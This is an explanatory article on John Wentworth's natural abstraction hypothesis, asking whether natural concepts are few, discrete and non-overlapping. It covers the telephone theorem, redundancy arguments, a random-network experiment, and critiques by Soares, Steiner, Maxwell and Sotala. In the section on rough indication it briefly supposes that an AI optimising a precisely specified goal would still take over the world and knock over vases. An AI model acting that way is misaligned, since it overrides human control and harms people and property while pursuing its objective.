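# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Are Natural Concepts Few, Discrete and Non-Overlapping?

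## What the claim says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different minds, human or artificial, will summarise the world with much the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes only some summaries useful for prediction. If this is right, almost any mind that had to deal with trees would form the concept "tree". John Wentworth, who works on the theory behind AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), developed the hypothesis in a long series of online essays.

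One part of the hypothesis concerns natural concepts as a collection. Wentworth thinks they are discrete, meaning that a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but will not find a continuum of slightly different tree-like concepts to choose from. The summary that natural concepts are few, discrete and non-overlapping combines several claims, and Wentworth and his interpreters have made only some of them.

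### Abstractions

An abstraction, in this literature, is a summary of a system that keeps only the detail needed for some class of predictions and drops most of the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) explains the idea with a computer chip, extending an example from Wentworth. At the lowest level the chip is a mass of moving electrons, and nobody could work with a description of them all. An engineer who records only the voltages at various points drops almost all of that detail but can still predict the chip's behaviour nearly as well. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit. An abstraction leaks when a detail it dropped turns out to matter, which happens rarely if the abstraction is good.

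An abstraction is a function F that takes a low-level system X and returns a summary F(X). Most such functions are useless. If the engineer threw away information about the electrons at random, the summary would almost certainly omit something crucial and keep unneeded detail.

A natural abstraction is, roughly, a summary that a wide range of minds would learn and use because of how the world is structured. What a good summary has to keep depends on what its user wants to predict, so each mind could in principle need its own. Jenner and colleagues give a reason to expect many minds to share the same ones. Distant things mostly do not affect one another in predictable ways, so most details are of no use to a distant observer. A mouse running from a cat has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise washes out those small effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position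 and direction do affect the mouse, and they would matter just as much to many creatures with quite different aims.

### The statement of 2021

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system can be described with far fewer numbers than the system itself, and that these short summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that these summaries are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones.

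In his examples, a few variables can replace a great many. If balls bounce around without friction in a box, a full description needs six numbers for each ball's position and velocity, or 6,000 for a thousand balls. Chaos soon leaves only the conserved quantities useful for prediction, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. A gear inside a gearbox can be described by one number, its angle of rotation. An early scientist studying a sled on a slope could have listed billions of things that might affect its speed, but would have had to control perhaps a dozen.

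Wentworth then split the hypothesis into three sub-claims. The first, abstractability, is that short summaries of this kind exist for most physical systems. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same abstractions. He regarded the first two as empirical questions and hoped that theorems would settle much of the third.

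This statement could be true even if the possible summaries formed a continuum, with no gaps between them. Every system would still have a short summary, and every mind would still learn approximately the same one, but "approximately the same" would cover endless near-duplicates. Wentworth also wrote that, if the hypothesis is true, one can specify human concepts "precisely and unambiguously", but that conclusion needs a further premise.

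### Gaps between concepts

Wentworth supplied the premise in his replies to comments on the post. One commenter had objected that concepts depend on the task. Sailors who practise traditional Polynesian navigation have great trouble understanding bird's-eye maps, and Western anthropologists had considerable trouble understanding the Polynesian method, though both groups deal with the same sea. Wentworth granted that values affect which concepts a mind forms. An alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably lack the concept of a tree, as would an alien that had never observed the Earth.

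He did not accept that values affect which concepts are available. He expected the space of abstractions to be approximately discrete, so that a mind can use the concept "tree" or do without it, but no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to it. He wrote that "there is no continuum of tree-like abstractions." This matters to him for alignment because, if he is right, someone who wants to define a human concept precisely does not first need a detailed model of human values.

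Wentworth gave another reader the example of snow. A tribe on an island near the equator may never form the concept. But if two people both have it, he argued, their intuitive notions of snow will not be arbitrarily close and yet different, so pointing closely enough at the concept identifies it unambiguously. He used this to explain how people can learn a word from a manageable number of examples. He also allowed for finer and coarser concepts, and set no limit on how fine they may get. A language could have seventeen notions of snow, and he held that each would be just as unambiguous.

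Wentworth treats verbal definitions as imperfect stand-ins for the concepts in people's heads, so two people can define snow slightly differently and still share the same concept. When people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned something about a concept they already had. They did not decide that trees are not made of cells and that they had been looking at "cell-trees" instead. Much of the apparent counterevidence to the claim is therefore inconclusive, because a slight difference between definitions does not establish a difference between concepts. The claim is also harder to test, because a tester needs some way to examine a concept without relying on its definition.

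"Discrete" here describes the set of abstractions, not the values each abstraction takes, so a continuous quantity such as temperature is no objection to the claim. The whole numbers are discrete in this sense because each has nearest neighbours (those of 7 are 6 and 8), while the fractions are not, because another fraction lies between any two. We can measure how close two numbers are by subtracting, but Wentworth gives no equivalent for concepts in his replies and leaves "arbitrarily close" to intuition. This makes the claim imprecise, because two concepts may keep very different information but pick out nearly the same objects, or the reverse.

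Wentworth said more about "approximately" in reply to a reader, who compared concepts to the palette of 100 colours that a program might choose to compress a picture of a dog. The best palette changes slightly if the measure of error changes slightly or the dog is photographed from another angle. The reader argued that concepts should likewise shift with small changes in a mind's values, training and senses. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that fall into six clusters. Different algorithms will draw the clusters slightly differently. An algorithm may also find only two clusters if it uses just the vertical axis, or three if it uses just the horizontal. But he would not expect a smooth range of intermediate answers between six clusters and one. He therefore accepts that each concept varies slightly from mind to mind, but denies that the variation is large enough to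 fill the gaps between concepts.

### The four claims of 2023

Jenner and colleagues gathered such remarks into a numbered list, which they presented as a description of Wentworth's views. They confirmed their understanding with him in person. The relevant part here is what they call the universality hypothesis, that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. They divide it into four claims.

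Claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. A mind is much smaller than the universe, so it has to leave out nearly everything. Under 1a, a large class of minds each learn some part of the same relatively small body of information. For example, one mind may track a rotating gear's speed and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. It is unsettled which minds belong to this class. Wentworth's hypothesis at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

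Claim 1b is that the space of abstractions used by most cognitive systems is roughly discrete. Claim 1a does not imply this, as the gear example shows. Suppose one mind tracks the gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only the product of the speed raised to one power and the temperature raised to another. Both minds draw on the same small body of information, but the powers can vary smoothly, and each choice of powers gives an abstraction that keeps slightly different information.

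Suppose one gear turns at 2 revolutions per second at a temperature of 300 kelvins, and another at 3 revolutions per second at 200 kelvins. A mind that tracks only speed times temperature gets 600 for both and cannot tell them apart. A mind that raises the temperature to the power 1.1 before multiplying can tell them apart, because it gets about 1,061 for the first gear and 1,019 for the second. Powers closer to 1, such as 1.05 or 1.01, give further mixtures, as close to the plain product as we like. If minds used all of these, no one could tell which one a given mind used without measuring the power exactly. Under 1b, minds do not use all of these, because speed and temperature are natural abstractions of a gear and arbitrary mixtures of the two are not.

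Wentworth's mathematical work at the time did not rule the mixtures out. It characterised natural abstractions through redundancy, so the gear's speed qualifies because one can estimate it from any small patch of the gear. But one can estimate the temperature the same way, and therefore any mixture of the two. Jenner and colleagues point this out, and add that none of the theorems then available showed any discreteness, since the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once and did not divide it into separate concepts. Wentworth replied that he basically agreed about the missing theoretical support. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, lists among the programme's outputs since then a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on natural latents, hidden quantities that meet a stricter condition than redundancy alone.

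Jenner and colleagues also attach a caveat to 1b, which matches the point Wentworth made with the palette. The best abstractions will sometimes differ slightly between minds, depending on their values and surroundings, so some natural abstractions will be a little ambiguous. The claim is only that this ambiguity is very small. They give no figure for "very small", so a critic who wanted to refute 1b would first have to agree on one with its defenders.

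Claim 1c is that most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions. A person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but learns it from very few examples once it snows. The claim extends this to general-purpose minds of all kinds, though a larger mind may track things in more detail than a human can handle. Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that humans use every natural abstraction.

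These claims need not be true together. An AI system and its makers could each draw on the same perfectly discrete set of concepts but have none in common. 1b would then be true, but the system would be no less alien to them.

### What "few" can mean

"Few" may describe the length of each summary. Wentworth asserted in 2021 that these summaries are short, with one number for the gear and about a dozen for the sled. Short means short relative to the system, so a summary can still be enormous. Wentworth's example is the DNA that many similar trees share. It helps to predict things in many places because so many trees carry it, so it could be a natural abstraction even though no human brain can hold the summary. People can still refer to it and reason about it.

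"Few" may also mean few compared with all the concepts that a mind could conceivably have formed. A set could have billions of members and still be tiny by this standard. Wentworth relies on this comparison when he explains how people learn words. He argues that there must be far fewer possible meanings than possible arrangements of a mole of atoms (about 6 × 10²³ atoms). Claim 1a makes a similar comparison for information, most of which no mind in the class represents.

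"Few" may also mean a count small enough to fit in a printed list. Jenner and colleagues write of a "reasonably small, discrete set", but neither they nor Wentworth give a number. One reader of the 2021 post, who doubted that any single set of abstractions is the right one, expected the useful abstractions to be manageable in number, which is about the closest anyone in the exchange came to a count. A discrete set need not be small, since the whole numbers are discrete and infinite, and every finer kind of snow that Wentworth admits makes the list longer.

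### What "overlap" can mean

Two concepts blend if a continuous series of intermediate concepts joins them, as mixtures of the two join speed to temperature. Blending is one sense in which concepts can overlap. Wentworth denies it when he denies that there is a continuum around "tree". Claim 1b is the same denial with the caveat that some ambiguity exists, though little enough that natural abstractions "don't just blend into each other".

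Abstractions can also share information, so knowing the value of one helps you predict the value of the other. A gear that spins fast in a dry bearing heats up, so you can estimate its temperature from its speed, but speed and temperature are still two abstractions. Neither Wentworth's replies nor claims 1a to 1d rule this out, and the standard examples depend on it. Someone who knows all the voltages in the chip can work out its logical state, and you know that it is snowing if you know which of seventeen kinds of snow is falling.

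Finally, categories can cross-cut, meaning they share some members but neither contains the other. "Pet" and "mammal" cross-cut, for example, because a dog is both, a goldfish is only a pet and a whale is only a mammal. Wentworth's remarks on snow do not address cross-cutting, because a finer category of snow lies wholly inside the coarser one. Jenner and colleagues liken natural abstractions to natural kinds, the philosophers' term for categories that correspond to real structure in the world. Philosophers disagree about whether natural kinds can cross-cut, so the comparison does not commit anyone to an answer for abstractions. Claim 1b is compatible with either answer.

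These texts therefore assert non-overlap only in the sense that natural abstractions do not blend into one another. When Jenner and colleagues use the word "overlap" in introducing 1c, they are comparing one mind's concepts with another's. They worry that there might be too little overlap, because a future AI system might use natural abstractions that people do not understand.

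## The case for a small, fixed set of concepts

Wentworth's reason for expecting few natural concepts comes from physics and develops the point about the mouse and the cat. Most detail is lost before it reaches a distant observer, so all observers have the same few things to track.

### How detail gets lost

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth argues from the speed of light that a thing can directly affect only what is next to it in space and time. Information about it must therefore pass through everything in between to reach a distant observer, and some is lost on the way. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the example of someone trying to work out a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The heat passes through many layers of air and the temperature drops predictably, so the observer can correct for the drop,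 but not for the small random currents along the way.

Chaos has the same effect over time. Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview is a table of billiard balls that collide without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. An error that doubles thirty times grows about a billionfold, enough to turn a nanometre into a metre, so an observer with ordinary instruments soon cannot predict any ball's position. Only conserved quantities such as the total energy remain predictable, as with the balls in the box.

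Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth, objected that a deterministic world loses no information, since its present state determines every later one. Wentworth answered that observers lose information. Rulers and eyes have limited precision, and a person has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe, so the state of those atoms cannot record the state of everything else. The argument therefore does not require the world to be fundamentally random.

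Nate Soares, who worked on the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later criticised Wentworth's mathematics, illustrates the hope behind it with a box of gas. Suppose you have to predict the velocity of one numbered particle a long time from now. You could get it right if you knew the starting state precisely enough and had the computing power to follow every collision. Anyone with much less, human or superintelligence, can do no better than a standard probability distribution of velocities in which the only free quantity is the average energy. A slightly cleverer mind would not discover another quantity, such as a "double-energy", that predicts a little better.

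Energy in a gas is therefore clearly separate from similar concepts, and any mind that wants to make this prediction has to use it in some form. It is still unclear whether the concepts of trees and windows are as distinct and as hard to avoid. Soares called the idea that they are a "wild hope", though he shared it.

### The telephone theorem

In the game of Telephone, players stand in a line and whisper a message from one to the next. The final message is usually nonsense, though it may still be about the right length. Wentworth models influence at a distance in the same way, as a Markov chain. This is a sequence X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … where each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The messages could be the states of successive layers of air around the toaster, or successive snapshots of a gas.

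Mutual information, written I(X₀; Xₜ), measures in bits how much you learn about the original message from the message at step t. According to the telephone theorem, this amount approaches a limit as the line gets longer. The information that remains in the limit passes along without further loss, and the rest eventually disappears.

Jenner and colleagues wrote out a full proof, and its outline is short. No player can add information about the original that the previous player did not have, so I(X₀; Xₜ) never rises. It cannot fall below zero either. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit, so far enough down the line the drop between step t and any later step t + k is as small as you like. In a Markov chain that drop equals I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ), the amount that someone who already had the later message could still learn from the earlier one. Once this is almost zero,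 both messages justify almost the same probabilities for the original:

P(X₀ | Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ)

Only this conditional distribution survives. Wentworth writes it as a function fₜ(Xₜ) and calls the equation fₜ(Xₜ) = fₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₁) a deterministic constraint, meaning that some feature of each message always equals the same feature of the next. Length is such a feature if every player always whispers a message of the same length as the one they heard.

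To see how quickly information is lost, suppose the message is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each player flips it with probability 0.1. After one step, I(X₀; X₁) is 0.53 bits. Only 0.08 bits remain after five steps, 0.008 after ten, and about 0.0001 after twenty, when the bit matches its starting value 50.6% of the time, barely above chance. A bit that every player copies perfectly keeps its full 1 bit of information. If the message contains one bit of each kind, a distant listener effectively receives only the copied one.

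The split into "kept" and "lost" applies to the later part of the line. If the first player flips the bit with probability 0.1 and everyone after that copies it perfectly, 0.53 bits of information about the original reach every later player, however long the line is. A distant observer can therefore have partial information about the original.

Information can also get through when no single copy is reliable. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. If each cut is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, a typical piece is off by about 4.5 millimetres after twenty rounds, and the error keeps growing. But the average of the roughly one million pieces is off by only about 1 millimetre, and further rounds barely change it because the errors in so many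 independent cuts nearly cancel. The averages of successive rounds get closer together but never become exactly equal, so the constraint is deterministic only in the limit.

A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem shows only that the probabilities you assign to X₀ after seeing Xₜ contain all the information Xₜ has about X₀, and that you cannot go on losing information forever. The commenter suspected that Wentworth really wanted to replace those probabilities with something recognisable, such as the temperature of a gas or the average length of the strings, and saw no general way to find such quantities. This is a fair criticism, because in the gas and string examples somebody already knew which quantity to look for.

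### An experiment with a random network

In early numerical work, Wentworth tested how much information carries between distant parts of a system not designed to have neat summaries. He generated a random network of 50,000 variables on a plane, each linked only to near neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus independent noise that followed a bell curve, which makes the network "linear-Gaussian". He meant it to resemble a solid object whose molecules jostle one another. He then picked three neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each, far apart, and calculated how many numbers it takes to summarise the information in one neighbourhood that is relevant to another.

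For a network of this kind, the covariance matrix between two neighbourhoods determines how many variables a full summary needs. The matrix lists how strongly each variable in one neighbourhood varies together with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, splits it into separate channels. Each channel links a weighted mixture of variables in one neighbourhood to a weighted mixture in the other, and its strength is called its singular value. A full summary needs as many variables as there are channels with a strength above zero.

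The strengths fell steeply. Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list the first five as about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. He attributed the smallest values to rounding error and concluded that a full summary needs at most seven variables, and probably about three. When he compared the first neighbourhood with the third, he found at most eight and again probably three. Two of the three were nearly the same variables as before, with correlations of about 0.996, so observers in two places would want largely the same summary. When he widened a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the size of the summary did not.

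Wentworth reported that the result depended on the set-up. It failed when two neighbourhoods were very close together or overlapped. In random networks with no spatial layout, where any two points are only a few links apart, the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables and matched less reliably. With weak links, noise wiped out everything at a distance, and with strong links, a single pattern dominated the whole network. Wentworth set the link strength at the border between these two cases because he expected a system that had short summaries there to have them at every strength.

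The experiment is decent evidence that a system with local links has short summaries, but much weaker evidence for a discrete set of concepts. Any three independent mixtures of the three summary variables would carry the same information, as with the speed and temperature of the gear. The strengths also shrink by large factors with no clear cutoff, so the length of the summary depends partly on how small a contribution one ignores. People have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network, so the experiment could not test whether the summaries match human concepts.

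Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but he gave this up within six months. The path of a chaotic system can wander far off and then return close to where it began. Nobody can tell from small regions alone whether that will happen, so nobody can tell from them which information chaos will wipe out. He later reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules, and that this "basically did not work". He wrote that a related calculation on an image-generating network worked quite well, but by early 2023 he had written up neither attempt. The linear-Gaussian network therefore remains the only one of these tests with figures that others can examine.

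### Why the set would be the same for everyone

The telephone theorem does not by itself yield one set of concepts for all minds. It concerns one original message and one line of players, and changing either could change which information survives. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another, and Wentworth agreed that an observer may get different abstractions in different directions. The commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* objected that the theorem fixes what you want to predict and moves your source of information further and further from it, whereas someone who stands next to an object and wants to predict many different distant things might still need all of its detail.

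To address this, Wentworth defined the surviving information through redundancy, without reference to any particular line. His procedure starts with the recorded values of a collection of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. It repeatedly picks one variable at random, erases its value, and draws a new one from the probabilities that the other variables imply. The redundant information is whatever you can still infer about the original values after many repetitions, and it must have been present in more than one place.

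Suppose ten cards all have the same letter, and each also has a digit unrelated to the others. If you erase one card, you can restore its letter from the other nine, but you have to pick its digit at random. After you have done this to every card, the original digits are gone and the letter is still there.

Wentworth argued that anything that survives along a line of messages must be redundant in this sense. Each variable belongs to at most one layer of the line, so redrawing a variable leaves the layers further out unchanged, and you can still read the surviving information from them. Jenner and colleagues set out the argument but cautioned that it was a sketch and that they were not sure it could become a proof. If the argument is right, one body of information contains whatever survives in any direction. *The Telephone Theorem* already describes such a "global ontology", a single scheme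 that contains all the natural abstractions of an environment, with each mind estimating some part of it.

This supports the thesis that values select concepts from a set they did not create. A mind's interests and position determine which redundant information it learns, but not which information is copied from place to place. Wentworth compares this to the conservation of energy. Aliens might do physics in a radically different way, but their predictions would be wrong if they violated energy conservation. In the AXRP interview, he argues that the point also applies to minds that want to change things. An agent can influence distant things only through the channels that carry information to them, so it ends up caring about the same summaries as an agent that only wants to predict.

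The argument supports a fixed body of information more than a fixed set of concepts, since minds could still divide the same information in different ways. It also has a problem with finite collections. Soares learned from questioning Wentworth that a theorem based on resampling needs infinitely many variables, and that the result for an infinite collection is not the limit of the results for larger and larger finite ones. Soares objected that the theorem therefore cannot explain the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows.

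A simple example has this problem. Suppose a thousand people each hear the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each mishears it with probability 0.1. If you keep erasing and redrawing what they heard, one person at a time, an extremely unlikely run of redraws will eventually reverse the majority. After enough time the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, so no information about the answer survives forever. The same is true for a million people or a billion. With infinitely many people, redrawing one at a time never reverses the majority, and a full bit survives.

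One could require only that information last a very long time. With a thousand people, the reversal would take so long that we could ignore it. But then someone has to decide how long is enough, and the sharp distinction between kept and lost information becomes a matter of degree.

Jenner and colleagues have a similar objection to infinite distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away. In another galaxy it is an irrelevant detail that noise has washed out, and at the heat death of the universe nobody will be able to recover it. Most concepts that people care about apply at distances in between. They ask whether the levels of abstraction at those distances are clearly separate or change smoothly from one to the next. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed with the criticism and had been working on finite versions. If the transition is smooth, the set of concepts may not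 be fixed, because an observer's distance could shift the boundaries of the available concepts as well as affect the choice among them.

### What a rough indication could do

If the set of concepts is fixed and has gaps between its members, a rough indication of a concept would identify it exactly, just as a reading of 7.2 identifies 7 if you know that the true answer is a whole number. This works as long as the error is less than half the distance to the nearest alternative. Without gaps, 7.1 and 7.25 are also candidates, and better readings can only narrow the range.

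Wentworth wants a small, fixed set of concepts because it would help people tell an AI system what they mean. Written descriptions of a goal are imperfect, and a system that pursues one hard enough tends to satisfy it in ways nobody intended. If a description only has to be closer to the intended concept than to any other, small flaws in it don't matter. Wentworth hopes that people could then formally specify "strawberry on a plate" so that an AI system optimising for it would really produce a strawberry on a plate. He does not claim that such a system would be safe, and wrote that it would still be willing to take over the world and knock over vases in the process.

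A known set of concepts would also narrow the search for human values. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that people care about trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. If these everyday things are natural abstractions, researchers could ignore nearly all the goals that one could define in terms of the universe's fundamental state. He expects a similar benefit for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers would know what to look for.

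The argument from rough indication works only if the gaps between concepts are wide compared with the errors people make when they describe what they want, and Wentworth has no measure of either. Levels of detail are also a problem. Someone who points at a white field might mean snow, wet snow or winter weather. The gesture fits all three even if they are perfectly distinct, so the person still has to convey which level they mean.

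Most importantly, the set has to include the intended concept. Otherwise, choosing the nearest concept in the set introduces an error, just as rounding a correct reading of 7.2 to 7 does. Human values may be missing from the set. Jenner and colleagues think it would be especially fortunate if human values were themselves natural abstractions that most AI systems learn. They think the hypothesis would still be useful if many simpler human concepts were natural but human values were not. People would then have to describe their values using those simpler concepts instead of pointing to a single one.

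### From conserved to few

The telephone theorem does not limit how much information survives. Jenner and colleagues stress that it holds even when every message is a perfect copy of the last. The message can be one bit long or a million. DNA, Wentworth's example of a summary too long for a human brain, comes close to perfect copying. A human genome has about three billion letters, and cells pass on nearly all of them each time they divide.

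The claim that little information survives is therefore empirical. Wentworth partly acknowledged this in the AXRP interview, where he said that most information "presumably" does not get through perfectly. The gas example supports this, since only a few quantities remain useful for predicting the gas, and so do the gearbox and sled examples. But little survives in those cases because of facts about gases, gears and sleds. The theorem adds only that whatever survives in the limit will pass along without further loss.

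Wentworth had sometimes claimed more. In one passage that Jenner and colleagues quote, he wrote that, according to the telephone theorem, the distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, one made of relatively few numbers. They replied that the theorem does not imply this, though they strongly agreed that our universe has good short summaries at large distances. Wentworth conceded the point in 2023. He wrote that he had been overexcited and had let intuitions from physics persuade him that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional in practice. In hindsight he considered this "arguably not true in general at all."

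Wentworth had also tried to reach short summaries through a result in statistics called the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Suppose you measure the same thing repeatedly and the errors follow a bell curve. However many measurements you take, their mean and standard deviation contain everything relevant, so you can throw the individual readings away. According to the theorem, a summary can stay a fixed size like this only for the exponential family, a convenient family of probability distributions that includes the bell curve and most of the distributions physicists use for gases. Wentworth extended the theorem from repeated measurements to networks of variables, and hoped to prove that natural abstractions take this convenient form too.

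Soares objected that the theorem assumes a short summary exists and derives the form of the distribution from that, whereas Wentworth needed to explain why short summaries exist at all. He also distinguished the hidden facts that make distant parts of a system independent from the summary of local evidence about those facts, which Wentworth had treated as the same thing. The summary can be long even when there are few hidden facts. For example, if you estimate a single number from measurements whose errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces frequent extreme outliers, no summary of fixed size preserves everything you could learn about the number, so you have to keep every reading.

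Wentworth accepted this, called it "a great big gap in the current theorems", and thanked Soares for pointing it out. He later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of a link between the extended theorem and redundant information was wrong, and that he thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. By May 2023 he was looking for a stronger foundation. *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023) describes the telephone theorem as his main foundation for the previous year and a half and offers a replacement. He later turned to natural latents in his work with Lorell.

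After these concessions, the physical argument still gives a reason to expect short summaries in many systems, but no general theorem supports it. Soares accepts the example of energy in a gas, but he guesses that there are "lots and lots" of natural abstractions once the notion is loose enough to include windows, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives heavily influence which ones it pays attention to. If he is right, a fixed set could exist and still be of limited use for alignment, because researchers would still not know which of its many concepts a given AI system had learned.

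## The case that there are too many, or that the set depends on the observer

Soares's guess that natural abstractions are numerous matters most for human values, the concept that alignment researchers would most like to point to. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, argues in *Take 4* (2022) that having too many natural abstractions would be a problem, as well as having too few. People usually worry about having too few, because "human values" might then not be among them, leaving an AI system and its makers without a common target.

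### Many models of human values

People have several ways of describing one another, and more than one of them includes something called "human values". For example, a smoker may want to quit. An economist who infers her values from what she buys will conclude that she values cigarettes, while a friend who goes by what she says will conclude that she values quitting. A doctor who equates her values with her health will object to both the cigarettes and the wine she doesn't want to give up. An AI system that did her shopping would buy different things depending on which of these models of her values it used.

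If none of these abstractions is natural, the usual worry returns. If one of them is, Steiner finds it just as plausible that nearly all of them are. He adds that abstractions could form a continuum rather than a discrete set. The structure of the world would still mostly determine which concept is picked out. But the more concepts there are that resemble the intended one, the more carefully people have to choose the examples that define it, and the stricter they have to be about what counts as a good result.

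How much extra care this takes depends on whether the candidates are discrete, since examples can only narrow down a continuum. A well-chosen yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of candidates, so ten examples can single out one concept among 1,024, and twenty can single out one among about a million. A large number of candidates is only a modest problem by itself, as long as people can find examples that the candidates classify differently and know the right answer to each. People may not be able to do this for human values, because the models could match in everyday situations and differ only in situations that nobody has faced.

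Steiner added the next day that a mind may not learn all the natural abstractions available to it. A neural network that has found one way to solve a problem gains nothing by finding a second, so its starting point may largely determine which one it finds. He allowed that some abstractions may be indispensable for dealing with people, but he expected these to be concepts like "discrete object" rather than anything as specific as "human values".

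A commenter on *Take 4* replied that the plan does not need human values to be a natural concept. It would be enough for an AI system to complete a limited technical task without strange side effects and then shut down. If that task produced uploads (software copies of human minds), the larger problem would become much more tractable. Wentworth does not rely on human values being natural either. In a later comment, he put at least 85% probability on both the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures.

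### Degrees of naturalness

*Reply To* (also known as *Contra Steiner*) grants that there are many abstractions of human values but argues that some are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more of the algorithms that can efficiently learn about our universe favour it, and if it is easy to find in more of the universe's efficient descriptions. AI systems would then mostly use the most natural concept in a cluster of similar ones, and the others would matter less.

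The post applies this to "ideal values", the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its author guesses that the most natural concept in the area is "the minimal latents of ideal values" rather than ideal values themselves. In the comments, the author explained that this means a minimal model of what the various models of human values have in common.

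The comments underneath are sceptical. One reader pointed out that this seems to concede Steiner's point, since a system that tried to learn the values people want it to have would learn a different concept. A reader also asked what the minimal model could be used for. The author replied that it would be a safe target for a powerful system, but gave no argument. The smoker example supports these doubts. The three models of her values may all include wanting to stay alive and pay her rent, but what they share doesn't settle whether to buy the cigarettes.

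To solve Steiner's problem, a ranking by naturalness must also put the top concept well ahead of the next. If several concepts score almost the same, different AI systems could settle on different ones. The order may depend on how much weight each learning algorithm gets. The post's suggested weights are inversely proportional to efficiency, presumably by mistake, since they would count the least efficient learners most.

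### Useful abstractions and unique ones

John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 post, distinguished two hypotheses. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that short summaries are enough for broad classes of prediction. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is one natural set of these summaries, so people and AI systems end up with the same set. Wentworth's sled example supports the first hypothesis, but alignment becomes much easier only if the second is true.

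The unique hypothesis predicts one natural scientific theory for each phenomenon. Maxwell thought that the existence of competing scientific schools more or less disproves this. He also pointed out that languages, cultures and even researchers in one field form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical, and that an AI system would be much less like a human brain. The useful hypothesis predicts that minds can succeed with different summaries. Maxwell was still optimistic, because an AI system that collected enough useful abstractions would probably have the human ones among them. Someone would then have to identify the human ones.

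His other objection is to the claim that natural concepts are few. A learning system can usually predict a little better if it keeps a little more information. Someone who uses the gas laws to predict how a box of gas will behave can still improve the prediction by checking for air currents. Maxwell expected the gains to shrink after some number of variables but not to reach zero, and he noted that they might not drop sharply at any point. If they don't, the size of the set depends on how much accuracy a mind is willing to give up.

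A later commenter tried to reconcile the two hypotheses by treating all the information that survives at a distance as one unique abstraction, of which each mind learns a part. This resembles Wentworth's global ontology, and minds could still divide the information differently, as with the gear.

### Concepts made for a task

Kaj Sotala, the commenter who raised Polynesian navigation, thinks concepts depend on the job a person has to do and the tools available. A traditional navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third "reference" island and tracks its position against the stars. The reference island may be entirely imaginary, in which case it could not be the emergency refuge that some anthropologists took it for.

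Sotala's other example is land ownership. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes then raised the question of whether owners could forbid flights overhead, and the law changed so that they could not. Sotala reads this as a change in the concept of ownership. The old concept had served one set of purposes but began to obstruct another, so people redefined it to serve both.

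His explanation is that evolution favours creatures that are rewarded by the things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so a creature should group situations by what they mean for its rewards. If four different situations are each one step from food, it should form one concept for all four. "Adult" is a natural concept for a child because adults can help or hinder a child in ways that other children cannot. To learn which concepts are natural for people, Sotala would therefore study human psychology and innate values.

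Wentworth replied that values select concepts from a set that the environment fixes. This fits the navigators fairly well. Sotala can describe the reference island in a sentence, so outsiders did eventually learn the concept. But people can also learn the rules of cricket, which nobody thinks nature fixed, so being able to learn a concept does not prove that it was already in a natural set.

Wentworth treated the land case as a bad definition. In his view, people had a natural concept of ownership, wrote it down imperfectly, and corrected the wording when aeroplanes exposed the error. This is less convincing, because it is hard to see how anyone's concept of ownership could have settled the question before aeroplanes existed. A defender could accept that ownership is a convention and keep the claim for trees and gases, but the claim would then be less useful for alignment, which has to deal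 with human affairs. Maxwell similarly called the social sciences a notable exception to the success of short summaries, and said that human values seem to be part of what those sciences study.

### Pressure and a single particle

Martín Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, suggested to Wentworth that even in a gas, where customs play no part, pressure is useful to people only because they care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

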